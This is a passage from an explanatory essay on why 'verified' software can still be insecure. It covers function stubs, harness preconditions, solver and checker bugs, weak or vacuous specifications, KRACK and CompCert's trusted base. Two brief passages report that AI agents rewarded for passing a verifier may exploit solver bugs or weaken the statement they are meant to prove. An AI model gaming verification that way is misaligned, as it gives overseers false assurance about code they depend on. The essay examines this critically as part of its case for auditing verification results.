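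Bit-string arithmetic also cannot reveal the original fault on its own, because a solver's left shift has a defined result for every input and the fault exists only under the rules of C. Law (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] lib/bch*, fixed two similar shifts in the Linux kernel and noted that one of the kernel's compiler flags prevents them from causing incorrect machine code today. Anyone reporting a verification result therefore has to state which rules the model follows, such as the C standard or C as compiled with that flag.

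### Missing functions, memory and concurrency

Most checks cover only part of a program, so the functions that part calls need stand-ins, known as stubs or function models. Sinz's example is `memcpy`, which copies a block of data. If the stub specifies only that the first element of the target equals the first element of the source, a check on the second element raises a false alarm, because the stub allows any value there. If a real function changes a global variable and its stub doesn't, the check misses any fault that depends on that change.

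Kolyakov and colleagues found function models in 31% of the verification set-ups they examined. About half of the 1,456 models were contracts that the tools had also verified against the real functions. Another 39% were definitions written directly in harness files. These definitions may be accurate, but they lack that check. Only one of the 24 projects, Firecracker, had assertions that tested a model itself. Those assertions establish that its substitute for the system clock never runs backwards.

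A tool may also lack support for a function. In the experiment with 89 reintroduced defects, Amusuo and colleagues missed two because CBMC doesn't support `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer without checking its size. In the three cases that needed an extra source file, the invalid access happened in a called function outside the original scope.

Memory needs a model too. The usual one treats memory as a large array in which every store creates a new version. Two rules define what a later read returns:

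$$\text{read}(\text{write}(m, a, v), b) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } a = b \\ \text{read}(m, b) & \text{if } a \neq b \end{cases}$$

A read returns the value just stored if it uses the same address as the store, and otherwise the value its address already held. Sinz applies these rules to a program with a pointer to a pointer. The program makes q point to p while p points to x, then redirects p to y. The solver can derive that following q twice now leads to y.

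These rules don't define where one buffer ends and the next begins. A write one byte past the end of a buffer changes the neighbouring value, so the tool has to add a bounds check to every access. If someone switches those checks off, the model treats an overflow as an ordinary write.

Assumptions about pointers can also remove executions. More than half of the variable models in Amusuo and colleagues' proofs constrain a pointer to be non-null. When the pointer comes from a request for memory, this excludes every run in which the request fails, and such failures are realistic on a small embedded device.

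The translation tool can also contain errors. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces several reported bugs to this step. The verifier VerCors translated the types `int` and `short`, which normally have different ranges, to the same type. Nagini, a verifier for Python, did not carry forward changes to static fields (variables that all objects of a class share). In such cases, the verdict on the program can be wrong even if the solver answers correctly.

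Many encodings also assume that nothing else runs at the same time. For example, a function might read a length from shared memory, check that it is at most 16, and then read it again when copying the data. In a single-threaded model, both reads return the same number and the copy is safe. On a real system, another thread or a device could change the length between the two reads. Amusuo and colleagues missed one defect for a related reason. It appears only while the system is handling a timer event, which CBMC could not model.

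### Preconditions in the harness

A precondition is often necessary because a function may rely on its callers to pass sensible values. But it removes inputs from the check, and the verifier doesn't report how many. Kolyakov and colleagues found explicit preconditions in 63% of set-ups, usually one or two per harness. The number of preconditions is a poor guide to how much they exclude, since a single one can rule out every input.

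This happened in x86_64, a Rust library. One of its harnesses should have separated two addresses, A and B, at which the function deliberately stops with an error, from all the others, at which it should succeed. The condition for an ordinary address was, in effect, "the address is not A *or* it is not B". The "or" should have been "and", an error that is easy to overlook in a harness a few lines long. Since A and B differ, the condition is true of every address, and the assumption built on it left no inputs for the proof about ordinary addresses, so the proof passed. Kolyakov and colleagues found eight harnesses with mistaken conditions of this general kind and three more in which contradictory or ineffective conditions disabled some of the assertions.

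A coverage report can expose such mistakes. Amusuo and colleagues examined eight existing harnesses for FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The harness for incoming TCP packets fixed the packet length at an invalid value, so the function rejected the packet early and the check covered only 10.76% of the lines. The harness for replies from name servers covered 5.75%. Both checks missed almost all the code that handles network data. But high coverage doesn't rule out a bad precondition. A harness that allows only large packets may run every line and still miss a fault that only a small packet triggers.

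Where a precondition came from also matters. Amusuo and colleagues started with few restrictions, and when the checker reported a violation that seemed to come from an unrealistic input, they added the weakest precondition that removed it. They then checked whether the calling code could break the new precondition, and reported a defect if it could. This second step justifies the method, because without it a precondition can hide a real fault. They had no automated tool for this step and used "experience and intuition" to choose which preconditions to investigate.

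A precondition that is too weak can produce false counterexamples. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an AI agent translated programs into C, wrote C versions of the libraries from their documentation, and ran CBMC on the result. Of 72 counterexamples, 65 revealed real bugs and 7 were false, mainly because of wrong preconditions. A precondition that is too strict is more dangerous for a security claim, because it can rule out a real bug and leave an engineer no counterexample to investigate.

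### When the solver gives no answer, or a wrong one

A solver may fail to decide even an accurate formula. An SMT solver can return "unknown" instead of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". This is unavoidable for some kinds of formula, such as equations that multiply unbounded integers together, because no algorithm can decide all of them. The solver can also run out of time or memory. Of the 2,005 set-ups that Kolyakov and colleagues ran, 57 did not finish, 54 because of time or memory limits. These cases were concentrated in a few projects. One developer team had disabled twelve proofs in its automatic checks because they were too slow. A reviewer should check that a script doesn't count every result other than "satisfiable" as a pass, and that the published total of proofs includes those that never finished.

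Solvers are also large programs with bugs. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is a more serious error than a wrong "satisfiable". Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by putting the solver's values back into the formula, but an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to inspect, so a wrong one looks the same as a proof.

Researchers look for these errors by fuzzing solvers with generated formulas. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) reported 29 previously unknown critical bugs in three mature solvers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) includes an example in which Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula over bit strings, the kind of formula that encodes machine arithmetic.

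The search has continued since. *Once4All* (2025) fuzzed the newest development versions of Z3 and cvc5, another widely used solver, mainly in the default configuration that most people use. In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) fuzzed 27 compilers, solvers and other programs, including Z3 and cvc5, for six months and reported 135 bugs in total. In November 2026 *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* described wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from four solvers. One of them, Bitwuzla, which specializes in bit strings, misread formulas that define several names at once. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

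These findings come from deliberate searches for faults, so they don't give the error rate for ordinary verification. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested Boogie, a verifier that relies on Z3, with automatically generated programs and found no incorrect program that Boogie accepted. The paper attributes this to its generator, which was unlikely to produce the specially built constraints needed to expose solver bugs. Similarly, none of the solver faults in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* could arise from the queries that its own verified code generated.

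For ordinary code, a false "verified" result is more likely to come from a bad precondition or stub than from a solver bug. That could change if the code's author has something to gain from a false pass. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* points out that an AI agent rewarded for satisfying a verifier has an incentive to find solver bugs and any easier way to get the same verdict.

### Proof certificates

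A solver can give evidence for "unsatisfiable" by writing out its reasoning as a certificate, which a separate program then checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* illustrates the idea with four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first adds the conclusion "x" and cites conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false, so x must be true. The second step cites this conclusion and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false. No assignment is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver may have searched for hours to find such steps, but the checker only follows the citations, so it can be a much smaller program.

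SMT certificates also need steps for arithmetic, equality and other theories. *Lean-SMT* (2025) replays cvc5's proofs in Lean, whose small kernel checks them like any other Lean proof. On most benchmarks it took less than ten times as long as Ethos, a checker written in C++. Some checkers have not been proved correct and are trusted because they are simple. *PICID* (2025), a neural network verifier, uses the unverified checker Carcara for its proofs, on the grounds that Carcara is mature, checks fine-grained steps and is far smaller than PICID.

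Small checkers can be wrong too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found that a released version of the checker lrat-trim accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. The development version no longer has this fault. The project mostly uses two separately written checkers for each kind of certificate, both with machine-checked proofs. These checkers and a third chain for bit strings certified all 3,726 solver answers behind 20 pieces of verified Rust code, in about the time the original verification took. The code was the project's own, so this doesn't show how much of other people's code the checkers could handle.

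With a certificate, we no longer have to trust the solver, but we still have to trust the encoding. The "after fix" query for wolfSSL, for example, would have a valid certificate. We also need to check that the certificate matches the query, because a solver that misreads its input can give a valid proof of a different problem. The checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* therefore read the original query themselves.

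The project also checks the last stage of the translation from code to query, which turned out to be harder to get right. Four of six independent reviews found faults in its definition of what that stage should do, although the automatic validator had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, two trusted parsers read the same unusual name differently, and a false query passed as both validated and certified. The developers fixed this, then compared the parsers on two million generated inputs and found no other disagreement. The earlier stages, which turn Rust into the verifier's internal language, remain in the trusted base.

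## Checking the specification: whether the property proved is the security wanted

A verifier checks code against a specification, but it can't check whether the specification describes what people wanted from the program. That is in their heads, or at best in an English document, so somebody has to compare it with the specification. If the specification leaves something out, the program can be insecure even though the proof is valid, the encoding is exact and the bound covers every execution.

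Suppose a clinic's server has a function `read_record(user, n)` that returns patient record n from an array. Its specification requires the result to be record n for every n within the array. Code that simply looks up record n and returns it meets this specification, but it also lets every user read every patient's file, because the specification puts no condition on `user`.

### Five properties that "secure" can refer to

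People say "verified secure" about proofs of quite different properties. For each property, the last column of the table gives a fault that the clinic's server could still have after that property is proved.

| Property | What a proof rules out | A fault that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of crashes | Stopping with an error | The function returns the wrong record |
| Memory safety | Reading or writing memory outside the data that an operation may use | The function returns another patient's record, which is inside the array |
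| Functional correctness | Any result that the specification doesn't allow | Anyone may request any record, if the specification allows it |
| Integrity | Changes to data by someone without the right to make them | Anyone can read the data |
| Confidentiality | Any effect of secret data on what an outsider can observe | Someone without the right to do so deletes a record |

The first two properties, memory safety and freedom from crashes, are easy to confuse. In C, a read past the end of an array often returns whatever comes next in memory and the program continues, so a program that never crashes can still be unsafe. Rust stops the program at an out-of-bounds array index, which protects memory but lets anyone who can supply the index shut down the service. Tools can check for both kinds of fault by default because the rules are much the same for every program, but somebody has to write the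 other three properties for each one.

None of the five ensures that the server ever answers. Clarkson and Schneider define "guaranteed service" in *Hyperproperties* (2009) as the requirement that every request eventually gets a response. A bounded search cannot refute this just by finding a request that goes unanswered for k steps, because the response might come at the next step.

### Why confidentiality takes two executions

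Here is a bank's fee calculation. The amount of a payment and the fee are public, and the customer's balance is secret.

```
fee(amount, balance):
    f = 2
    if balance < amount: f = 5
    return f
```

Anyone who sees a fee of 5 learns that the balance is smaller than the payment. An ordinary assertion cannot catch this leak without also rejecting harmless programs, because it checks only the amount, balance and fee of a single run. A program that charges everybody 5 reveals nothing about anyone's balance, yet for an amount of 100 and a balance of 40 its run is identical to the leaking program's. Likewise, every run of the leaking program with a fee of 2 is also a run of a harmless program that charges everybody 2. So an assertion that accepts all harmless programs also accepts every run of the leaking one.

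The leak is in the difference between runs. Software Foundations' *Noninterference*, a textbook chapter, first tries to define secrecy from one execution and calls the attempt "a complete failure". Its working definition takes any public input p and any two secret inputs s₁ and s₂, and requires the public part of the output to be the same:

$$\forall p, s_1, s_2: \quad \text{pub}(f(p, s_1)) = \text{pub}(f(p, s_2))$$

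This property is called noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider coined "hyperproperty" for the wider class of properties that concern a set of executions taken together. The survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) puts information flow, knowledge and robustness in this class. Access control is a property of single executions, because one can check each operation against the requester's rights.

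Ordinary verifiers check one program at a time, so the standard remedy is to turn two runs into one program. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, gave the method its name. For the fee calculation, the harness is:

```
assume amount1 == amount2
f1 = fee(amount1, balance1)
f2 = fee(amount2, balance2)
assert f1 == f2
```

The two copies share only the public input. The solver looks for values that make the assertion on the last line fail, and finds, for example, an amount of 100 with balances of 40 and 250, which give fees of 5 and 2. If the bank makes the fee depend only on the amount, the assertion holds for every pair of balances.

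An older approach gives each variable a public or secret type and forbids secret values from reaching public variables. Reid, in *Secure information flow by self composition*, notes that this approach rejects a harmless program that writes a secret to its output and then overwrites it with 0. Self-composition accepts that program because it compares the final outputs, but its formula needs two copies of everything. Reid adds that the question is often undecidable and that results about parts of a program don't obviously combine into results about the whole.

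The assertion also compares only what its author lists. If one branch of the calculation took longer than the other, two runs could return the same fee after different times, and the check would still pass. The confidentiality theorem for the seL4 kernel doesn't cover timing either.

Some programs have to reveal something about a secret. A login check shows whether a guess matches the password, so two runs with the same guess but different passwords can give different answers, and strict noninterference rejects every useful version. The specification then has to state what the program may release. Specialists call this permitted release declassification. If the specification permits too much, the proof will succeed even though the program leaks.

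Refinement preserves guarantees about single executions, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a confidentiality policy. Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit counts as a refinement, because it does nothing the first system couldn't do, but it leaks the secret. The two-copy check avoids this problem because it requires a condition to hold for every pair of runs, and such a condition still holds after refinement removes some runs. The check is strict enough to reject the first system too, since two of its runs can output different values.

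### WPA2: a proof that survived the attack

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi traffic since the mid-2000s. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, the "four-way handshake", to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof about this handshake that covers the secrecy of the key and the identity of the two parties.

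In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the key-reinstallation attacks (KRACK), which make a device reinstall a key it is already using. Reinstalling the key resets the counter that numbers each encrypted message, and the encryption is safe only if no number repeats under the same key. An attacker within radio range could therefore decrypt traffic.

Both proved properties hold despite the attack, which doesn't reveal the key or let the attacker pose as either party in the handshake. But the proof did not model key installation, so it did not establish whether a device installs each key only once.

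Other proofs covered the encryption, on the condition that message numbers never repeat. The handshake proof did not establish that condition. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but that apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. Each proof was sound, but a reader could easily have assumed that together they proved the connection secure.

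Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identified three simplifications in the 2005 work, any one of which was enough to hide the attack:

- The model did not include the properties of the encryption layer.
- It included only one of the protocol's counters, and the proof relied on that counter always increasing, which is not true of devices that follow the standard.
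- It treated each part of the protocol as a straight line of steps, which left out the transitions that can reset a counter.

The main repair forbids a device from resetting the counter of a key that is currently installed. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally for their first countermeasures, and in 2018 they found attack variants that bypassed both those and a slightly different fix from IEEE, which maintains the standard.

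Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes key installation, the counters and the encryption. It makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker gets the key if a device ever uses a number twice with that key. The model exhibits the KRACK attacks when the repair is left out. For the repaired protocol, they proved in about 70 lemmas that the keys stay secret and that both parties are authenticated. The protocol prover Tamarin needed about two hours, with some manual guidance on three of the lemmas.

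That is much better evidence than the 2005 proof, but it still has limits. The model excludes side channels and mistakes in individual products. Cremers and colleagues also leave open whether a device could still reinstall a *group* key, which protects broadcast messages, in a way that lets an attacker replay old broadcasts. None of the properties they proved rules this out, so their theorems would remain true even if someone found such an attack.

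### Vacuous and weak specifications

The 2005 specification stated something useful and left out something else. Some specifications demand nothing at all.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. The example is a deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A language model that translates mathematics into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem has an impossible hypothesis, and Lean will accept a proof of the false conclusion.

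The simplest vacuity check keeps all the assumptions and replaces the property with "false". The proof should then fail. If it still passes, no execution satisfies the assumptions and reaches the assertion. This check would have caught the mistaken "or" that left the harness in the x86_64 library with no inputs to verify. However, a failed proof shows only that *some* execution reaches the assertion, which is a low standard.

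*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) presents a method for finding which parts of a program a proof needed. When a solver returns "unsatisfiable", it can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the conditions that already contradict one another. If the equation for a line of code is not in the core, the proof would still succeed with anything in place of that line. If the core contains no code, either the assumptions contradict themselves or the property is true of any program, as with the wolfSSL query. Tomb and Joshi implemented the method for Boogie and report a reasonable increase in running time.

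A specification can pass this coverage check and still be too weak. For example, a function that should return the largest number in a list might have the postcondition that its result is at least as large as every element. The proof needs every line of the usual loop, so the coverage is complete. But a function that always returns the largest integer the machine can store also meets the postcondition.

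Mutation testing finds this kind of weakness. The tester makes small changes to the program, such as deleting a line, reversing a comparison or returning a constant, and runs the verifier on each altered version. If a wrong version still verifies, the specification is missing a requirement, in this case that the result is one of the elements. The tester can also alter the specification. If the proof still succeeds after a precondition is removed, it didn't need that precondition.

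The results of mutation tests need interpretation. An altered program that verifies may behave the same as the original. One that fails to verify may still satisfy the specification, with the proof failing only because the loop invariants written for the original code no longer fit. Each altered version also requires another run of the verifier, which is a serious drawback when a single proof takes hours.

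You can also test a specification without the program, by checking it against examples of right and wrong results. For the list 5, 3, 7, the weak postcondition accepts 8 as the largest element, so one wrong result is enough to show that it is too weak. Valid inputs can test a precondition in the same way. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for generating code with specifications, includes a case in which a language model required k to be *less than* the number of distinct elements in a list. A test case in which k equaled that number, which is allowed, revealed the mistake.

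All of these methods start from what somebody has already written or thought of. In the clinic example, nearly any change to `read_record` would break the requirement that the result is record n, so mutation testing would give the specification a high score without revealing that it lacks a rule about who may request a record. Similarly, no change to the 2005 handshake model could have tested how keys are installed, because the model didn't include that step.

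### How often "verified" means little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how far acceptance by a verifier can diverge from a useful specification when language models write the code, the specification and the proof. They separate three "failure surfaces", which are three places where such a result can go wrong:

- **Verifier acceptance.** The verifier rejects the proof.
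- **Specification binding.** The verifier accepts the proof, but the postconditions don't refer to the separate specification that came with the code.
- **Specification fidelity.** They do refer to it, but it doesn't capture what the user asked for.

A short program tests binding by checking, without running the code, whether at least one postcondition names a function or predicate (a true-or-false condition) from the specification file. It takes less than ten milliseconds per component.

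In the first experiment, they reproduced another group's method, in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates the programs into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and ran the method ten times on each problem in three sets of short programming problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
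| Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the binding test | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten of the programs Dafny verified had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the programs compute the right answer.

The cause may simply be the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method. It contains a function with no postcondition and some example results, which Dafny *assumes* during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model reproduced this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting one acceptance rate, not the method. On HumanEval, 92.6% of the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests, but even where the programs worked, the acceptance rate was misleading about what had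 been proved.

Vempaty and colleagues also warn against reading a failed binding test as proof of vacuity. A postcondition written directly as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful, but it fails the test because it contains no name from the specification file. The test also passes a named predicate that is always true. The "any postcondition" row is therefore safer to cite, although it also counts trivial postconditions.

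The second experiment used their own system, VCG, which enforces the binding test. It produced 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 1,545 on another. Of these, 124 (11.5%) and 229 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain the failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

A less prominent figure is more direct evidence about specifications. On the second set, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the programs' preconditions and postconditions, partly with examples of right and wrong results, and only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. The code had already passed the tests, so most of the failures were presumably in the specifications.

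The problems were programming exercises, all the main results come from one model, and none of those results measures security. The researchers also have a product to promote. Emergence AI's *VCG* advertises the system's "integrity checks that reject vacuous verifications", which is stronger than the paper's own account of the binding test supports. But their recommendation takes little effort to follow: anyone who publishes an acceptance rate should also publish at least one measure of binding or fidelity.

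### Specification as the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that because language models now do much of the proof work, the hard part of verification is choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Before proving anything about a queue that several threads share, for example, someone must decide whether the property of interest is memory safety, the order of items or freedom from deadlock-like stalls. They must also decide whether to assume that memory can run out and which operations other threads can interrupt. An agent rewarded for satisfying the verifier can take a shortcut by weakening the statement it has to prove.

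One agent got 89.5% of its Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When a benchmark team asked Claude for a specification of how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps servers in agreement, Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

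Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, so the conclusion that specifications need experts is convenient for their employer. But most of the evidence they cite comes from other groups, and the results of Vempaty and colleagues agree with it. These studies measure particular models on particular tasks, so they don't show that specification will stay hard for language models.

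Despite these problems with specifications, writing one is useful even if the final theorem is imperfect. Tolmach and Klaus accept much of this argument. Their article begins with a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the company's toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Murray and van Oorschot call this use of proof "structured exploration", and on this view even an unfinished proof has value. Their best-known example is Gavin Lowe's discovery of a long-standing design flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to establish each other's identity.

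Critics can also identify flaws more precisely in a formal specification than in an informal assurance of security. Cremers and colleagues could name three simplifications in the 2005 proof that the handshake was secure because He and colleagues had written their model down.

But this benefit depends on a reader skilled enough to see what the specification is missing, and automated readers are not yet a dependable substitute. In a study of specifications for Rust code that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language-model judges missed a quarter of the faults. Before reading the theorem, a human reviewer can improve the chance of finding gaps by listing what an attacker must not be able to do, then looking for each item in the theorem. For the clinic's server, "read another patient's record" would be near the top of that list, and nothing in the specification of `read_record` corresponds to it.

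## Checking the link between the proof and the running program

Suppose the clinic adds the missing rule about who may see which record, and an engineer proves that the C code of `read_record` meets the new specification. The processor in the clinic's server never runs C. It runs machine code, and a good deal that the proof doesn't cover lies between the two:

- The compiler translates C into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions.
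- The assembler and linker turn the assembly into machine code and join it to other files and libraries.
- The runtime and the system libraries start the program, allocate memory and read files.
- Glue code, usually written by hand, carries data between the verified function and the network or disk.
- The configuration determines which options the compiler uses and which version of a function runs on a given processor.
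- Unverified neighbours share the program's memory. In C, a faulty image library in the same process can overwrite the array of patient records, whatever the engineer proved about `read_record`.

### CompCert's theorem

Most compilers come with no proof at all. CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, is the best-known exception. Its developers proved its translation correct in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, put the theorem into words: if the compiler succeeds, and the source program executes with no undefined behaviour, then the assembly program has the same observable behaviour. Observable behaviour includes the program's calls to external functions, in order. If $B(P)$ stands for the set of observable behaviours that program $P$ may have, the theorem for a source program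 $S$ and its compiled form $A$ is roughly

$$S \text{ has no undefined behaviour} \;\Rightarrow\; B(A) \subseteq B(S).$$

This is a refinement because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments.

The proof doesn't have to cover every algorithm inside the compiler. For example, CompCert uses unverified code to assign variables to processor registers, then checks the result. Similarly, a certificate checker can check an SMT solver's answer without a proof that the solver itself is correct.

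### What undefined behaviour takes out of the theorem

The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as writing past the end of an array, and anything may happen if a program performs one. The faulty loop that makes 17 writes to a 16-byte buffer therefore fails the theorem's condition, and CompCert's proof does not cover the compiled program. The seventeenth write may overwrite a neighbouring variable even though the compiler is correct, so a verified compiler does not protect a program from buffer overflows in its source.

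Undefined behaviour can even lead a compiler to remove a defence that the programmer wrote. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a case from Native Client, Google's sandbox for untrusted code. A routine reorganisation of the source introduced a 32-place shift of a 32-bit integer, which is undefined, and the compiler turned a sandboxing safety check into an instruction that does nothing. The C standard permits this, so a proof that the compiler was correct would not have prevented it.

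A second proof, that the source has no undefined behaviour, does help. CBMC's checks on array bounds and pointers cover some of it. The two proofs can be combined only if both use the same semantics for C, which is hard to establish. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the seL4 kernel. Heiser could not be certain that CompCert makes the same assumptions about C as the seL4 proofs do, so he preferred to compile with the ordinary compiler gcc and then check its output against the source.

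### Random programs against eleven compilers

The best early evidence on how much a compiler proof helps comes from Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah, who spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers and runs the resulting executables, each of which prints a checksum of the program's variables. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually identifies it.

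The vote is meaningful only if the program has exactly one correct result. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. Csmith must avoid them all or ensure that the compiler's choice doesn't affect the output, and this requirement causes most of its complexity.

By 2011 the researchers had reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison so that 1 was treated as greater than 255. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off, which is a common precaution.

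These figures are old, and the compilers were already improving at the time. Out of a million random programs, the share LLVM compiled incorrectly fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8.

Csmith found bugs in CompCert too. In six cases, the front end, which reads C and prepares it for the proved stages, silently produced wrong code. One case involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. Since `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, the result should always be 1, but the compiled program returned 0. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the compiler could emit an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted.

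The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation stages after about six years of processor time, though they found bugs in the optimisation stages of all the other compilers. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer brought more of the front end into the proof. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler that Csmith could not cause to generate wrong code. However, Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the tests did not cover those features.

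### CompCert's trusted base

Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé went through everything that CompCert's theorem takes on trust, in the official releases and in two extended versions.

| Part outside the proof | What they report |
|---|---|
| Rocq's proof checker | About one critical bug a year, which an honest developer is unlikely to hit by accident |
| Automatic translation of the compiler from Rocq into the language OCaml | No known bug that makes CompCert produce wrong code |
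| Front end and formal meaning of C | A few rare departures from the standard, one of which made an array 3 bytes long when it should have had 4 |
| Expansion of compound instructions, such as "copy this block of memory" | Silently wrong code for some memory copies, on four processor families |
| Printing of instructions as text | Some multiply-and-add instructions printed with their arguments in the wrong order |
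| Assembler and linker | Outside the theorem; a commercial tool compares the machine code with CompCert's output on some processors |
| Conventions for calling code from other compilers | Described in the manual but never formalised |

Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which expands instructions and prints them, and none was in the proved part. Researchers and developers found and repaired them, and Monniaux and Boulmé describe no attack that used one.

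In one group of faults, CompCert's formal description for three processor families omitted some of the registers that certain compound instructions overwrite. These faults did no harm because CompCert happened to keep no lasting values in those registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation that did, proved it correct, and released a compiler that generated wrong code even though every proof passed. Rerunning the proofs after each change would not catch this, because they all rely on the same false description.

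The theorem also assumes that a program's requests for memory always succeed. In principle, an optimisation that has been proved correct could therefore delete the programmer's check for a failed request. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this.

They think researchers have been worrying about the wrong parts. Specialists in proof assistants give a lot of attention to the translation into OCaml and to the axioms that connect it with outside code, but no bugs turned up there. The faults they did find came from tedious case-by-case programming, and ordinary systematic testing would catch most of them. Their first priority is to validate CompCert's description of the processor and its calling conventions against the real platform.

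The compiler options also affect what the proof covers. CompCert can accept inline assembly, or functions that receive whole data structures, but it handles these through steps outside the proof. If a user turns these options on, the theorem doesn't apply to the parts of the program that rely on them. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes software for nuclear safety systems whose developers compile with CompCert and strictly avoid its unproved extensions. A statement that a program was compiled with CompCert is therefore incomplete without the version and options.

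### Constant-time code

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret key by measuring how long a computation takes. Cryptographers therefore write "constant-time" code, in which no branch and no memory address depends on a secret. To select a or b according to a secret bit, they avoid an "if" and use a mask m, which is all ones or all zeros:

$$r = (a \mathbin{\&} m) \mathbin{|} (b \mathbin{\&} \lnot m)$$

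If m is all ones, r is a, and if m is all zeros, r is b. The processor performs the same steps in both cases.

A compiler may recognise that this formula chooses between values and replace it with a branch. Every input still gives the same result, so any theorem about results still holds, but the running time can now depend on the secret bit. CompCert's theorem compares observable events such as external calls, which don't include running time. Correct compilation, like other refinements, can therefore lose a confidentiality property that the source code had.

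Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes that clever compilers turn constant-time source code into branching code, and calls the problem systematic. Bhargavan is chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops the cryptographic library libcrux. The library's developers use careful coding practices to reduce the risk, but they prove nothing about side channels in the compiled program.

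A stronger guarantee must cover the instructions that actually run. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly implementation of the ML-KEM encryption standard, with proofs that it meets its specification and resists timing attacks. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library, works on a much larger scale. Language models wrote its algorithms in assembly for six processor families, and its Lean proofs cover both correctness and constant-time execution. Both accounts come from the projects themselves. These proofs also depend on a model of how each instruction behaves, including which instructions take a fixed time, and the processor may not match that model.

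Proofs can also start from a compiler's finished output. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Signal messenger's library. Keles points out that this approach avoids having to trust the compiler, but still relies on the models of the processor and the operating system.

### Glue code in three distributed systems

A compiler reads one file and writes another, but a server must handle networks that lose messages and disks that fill up. The server's verified core usually reaches the network and disk through unverified code.

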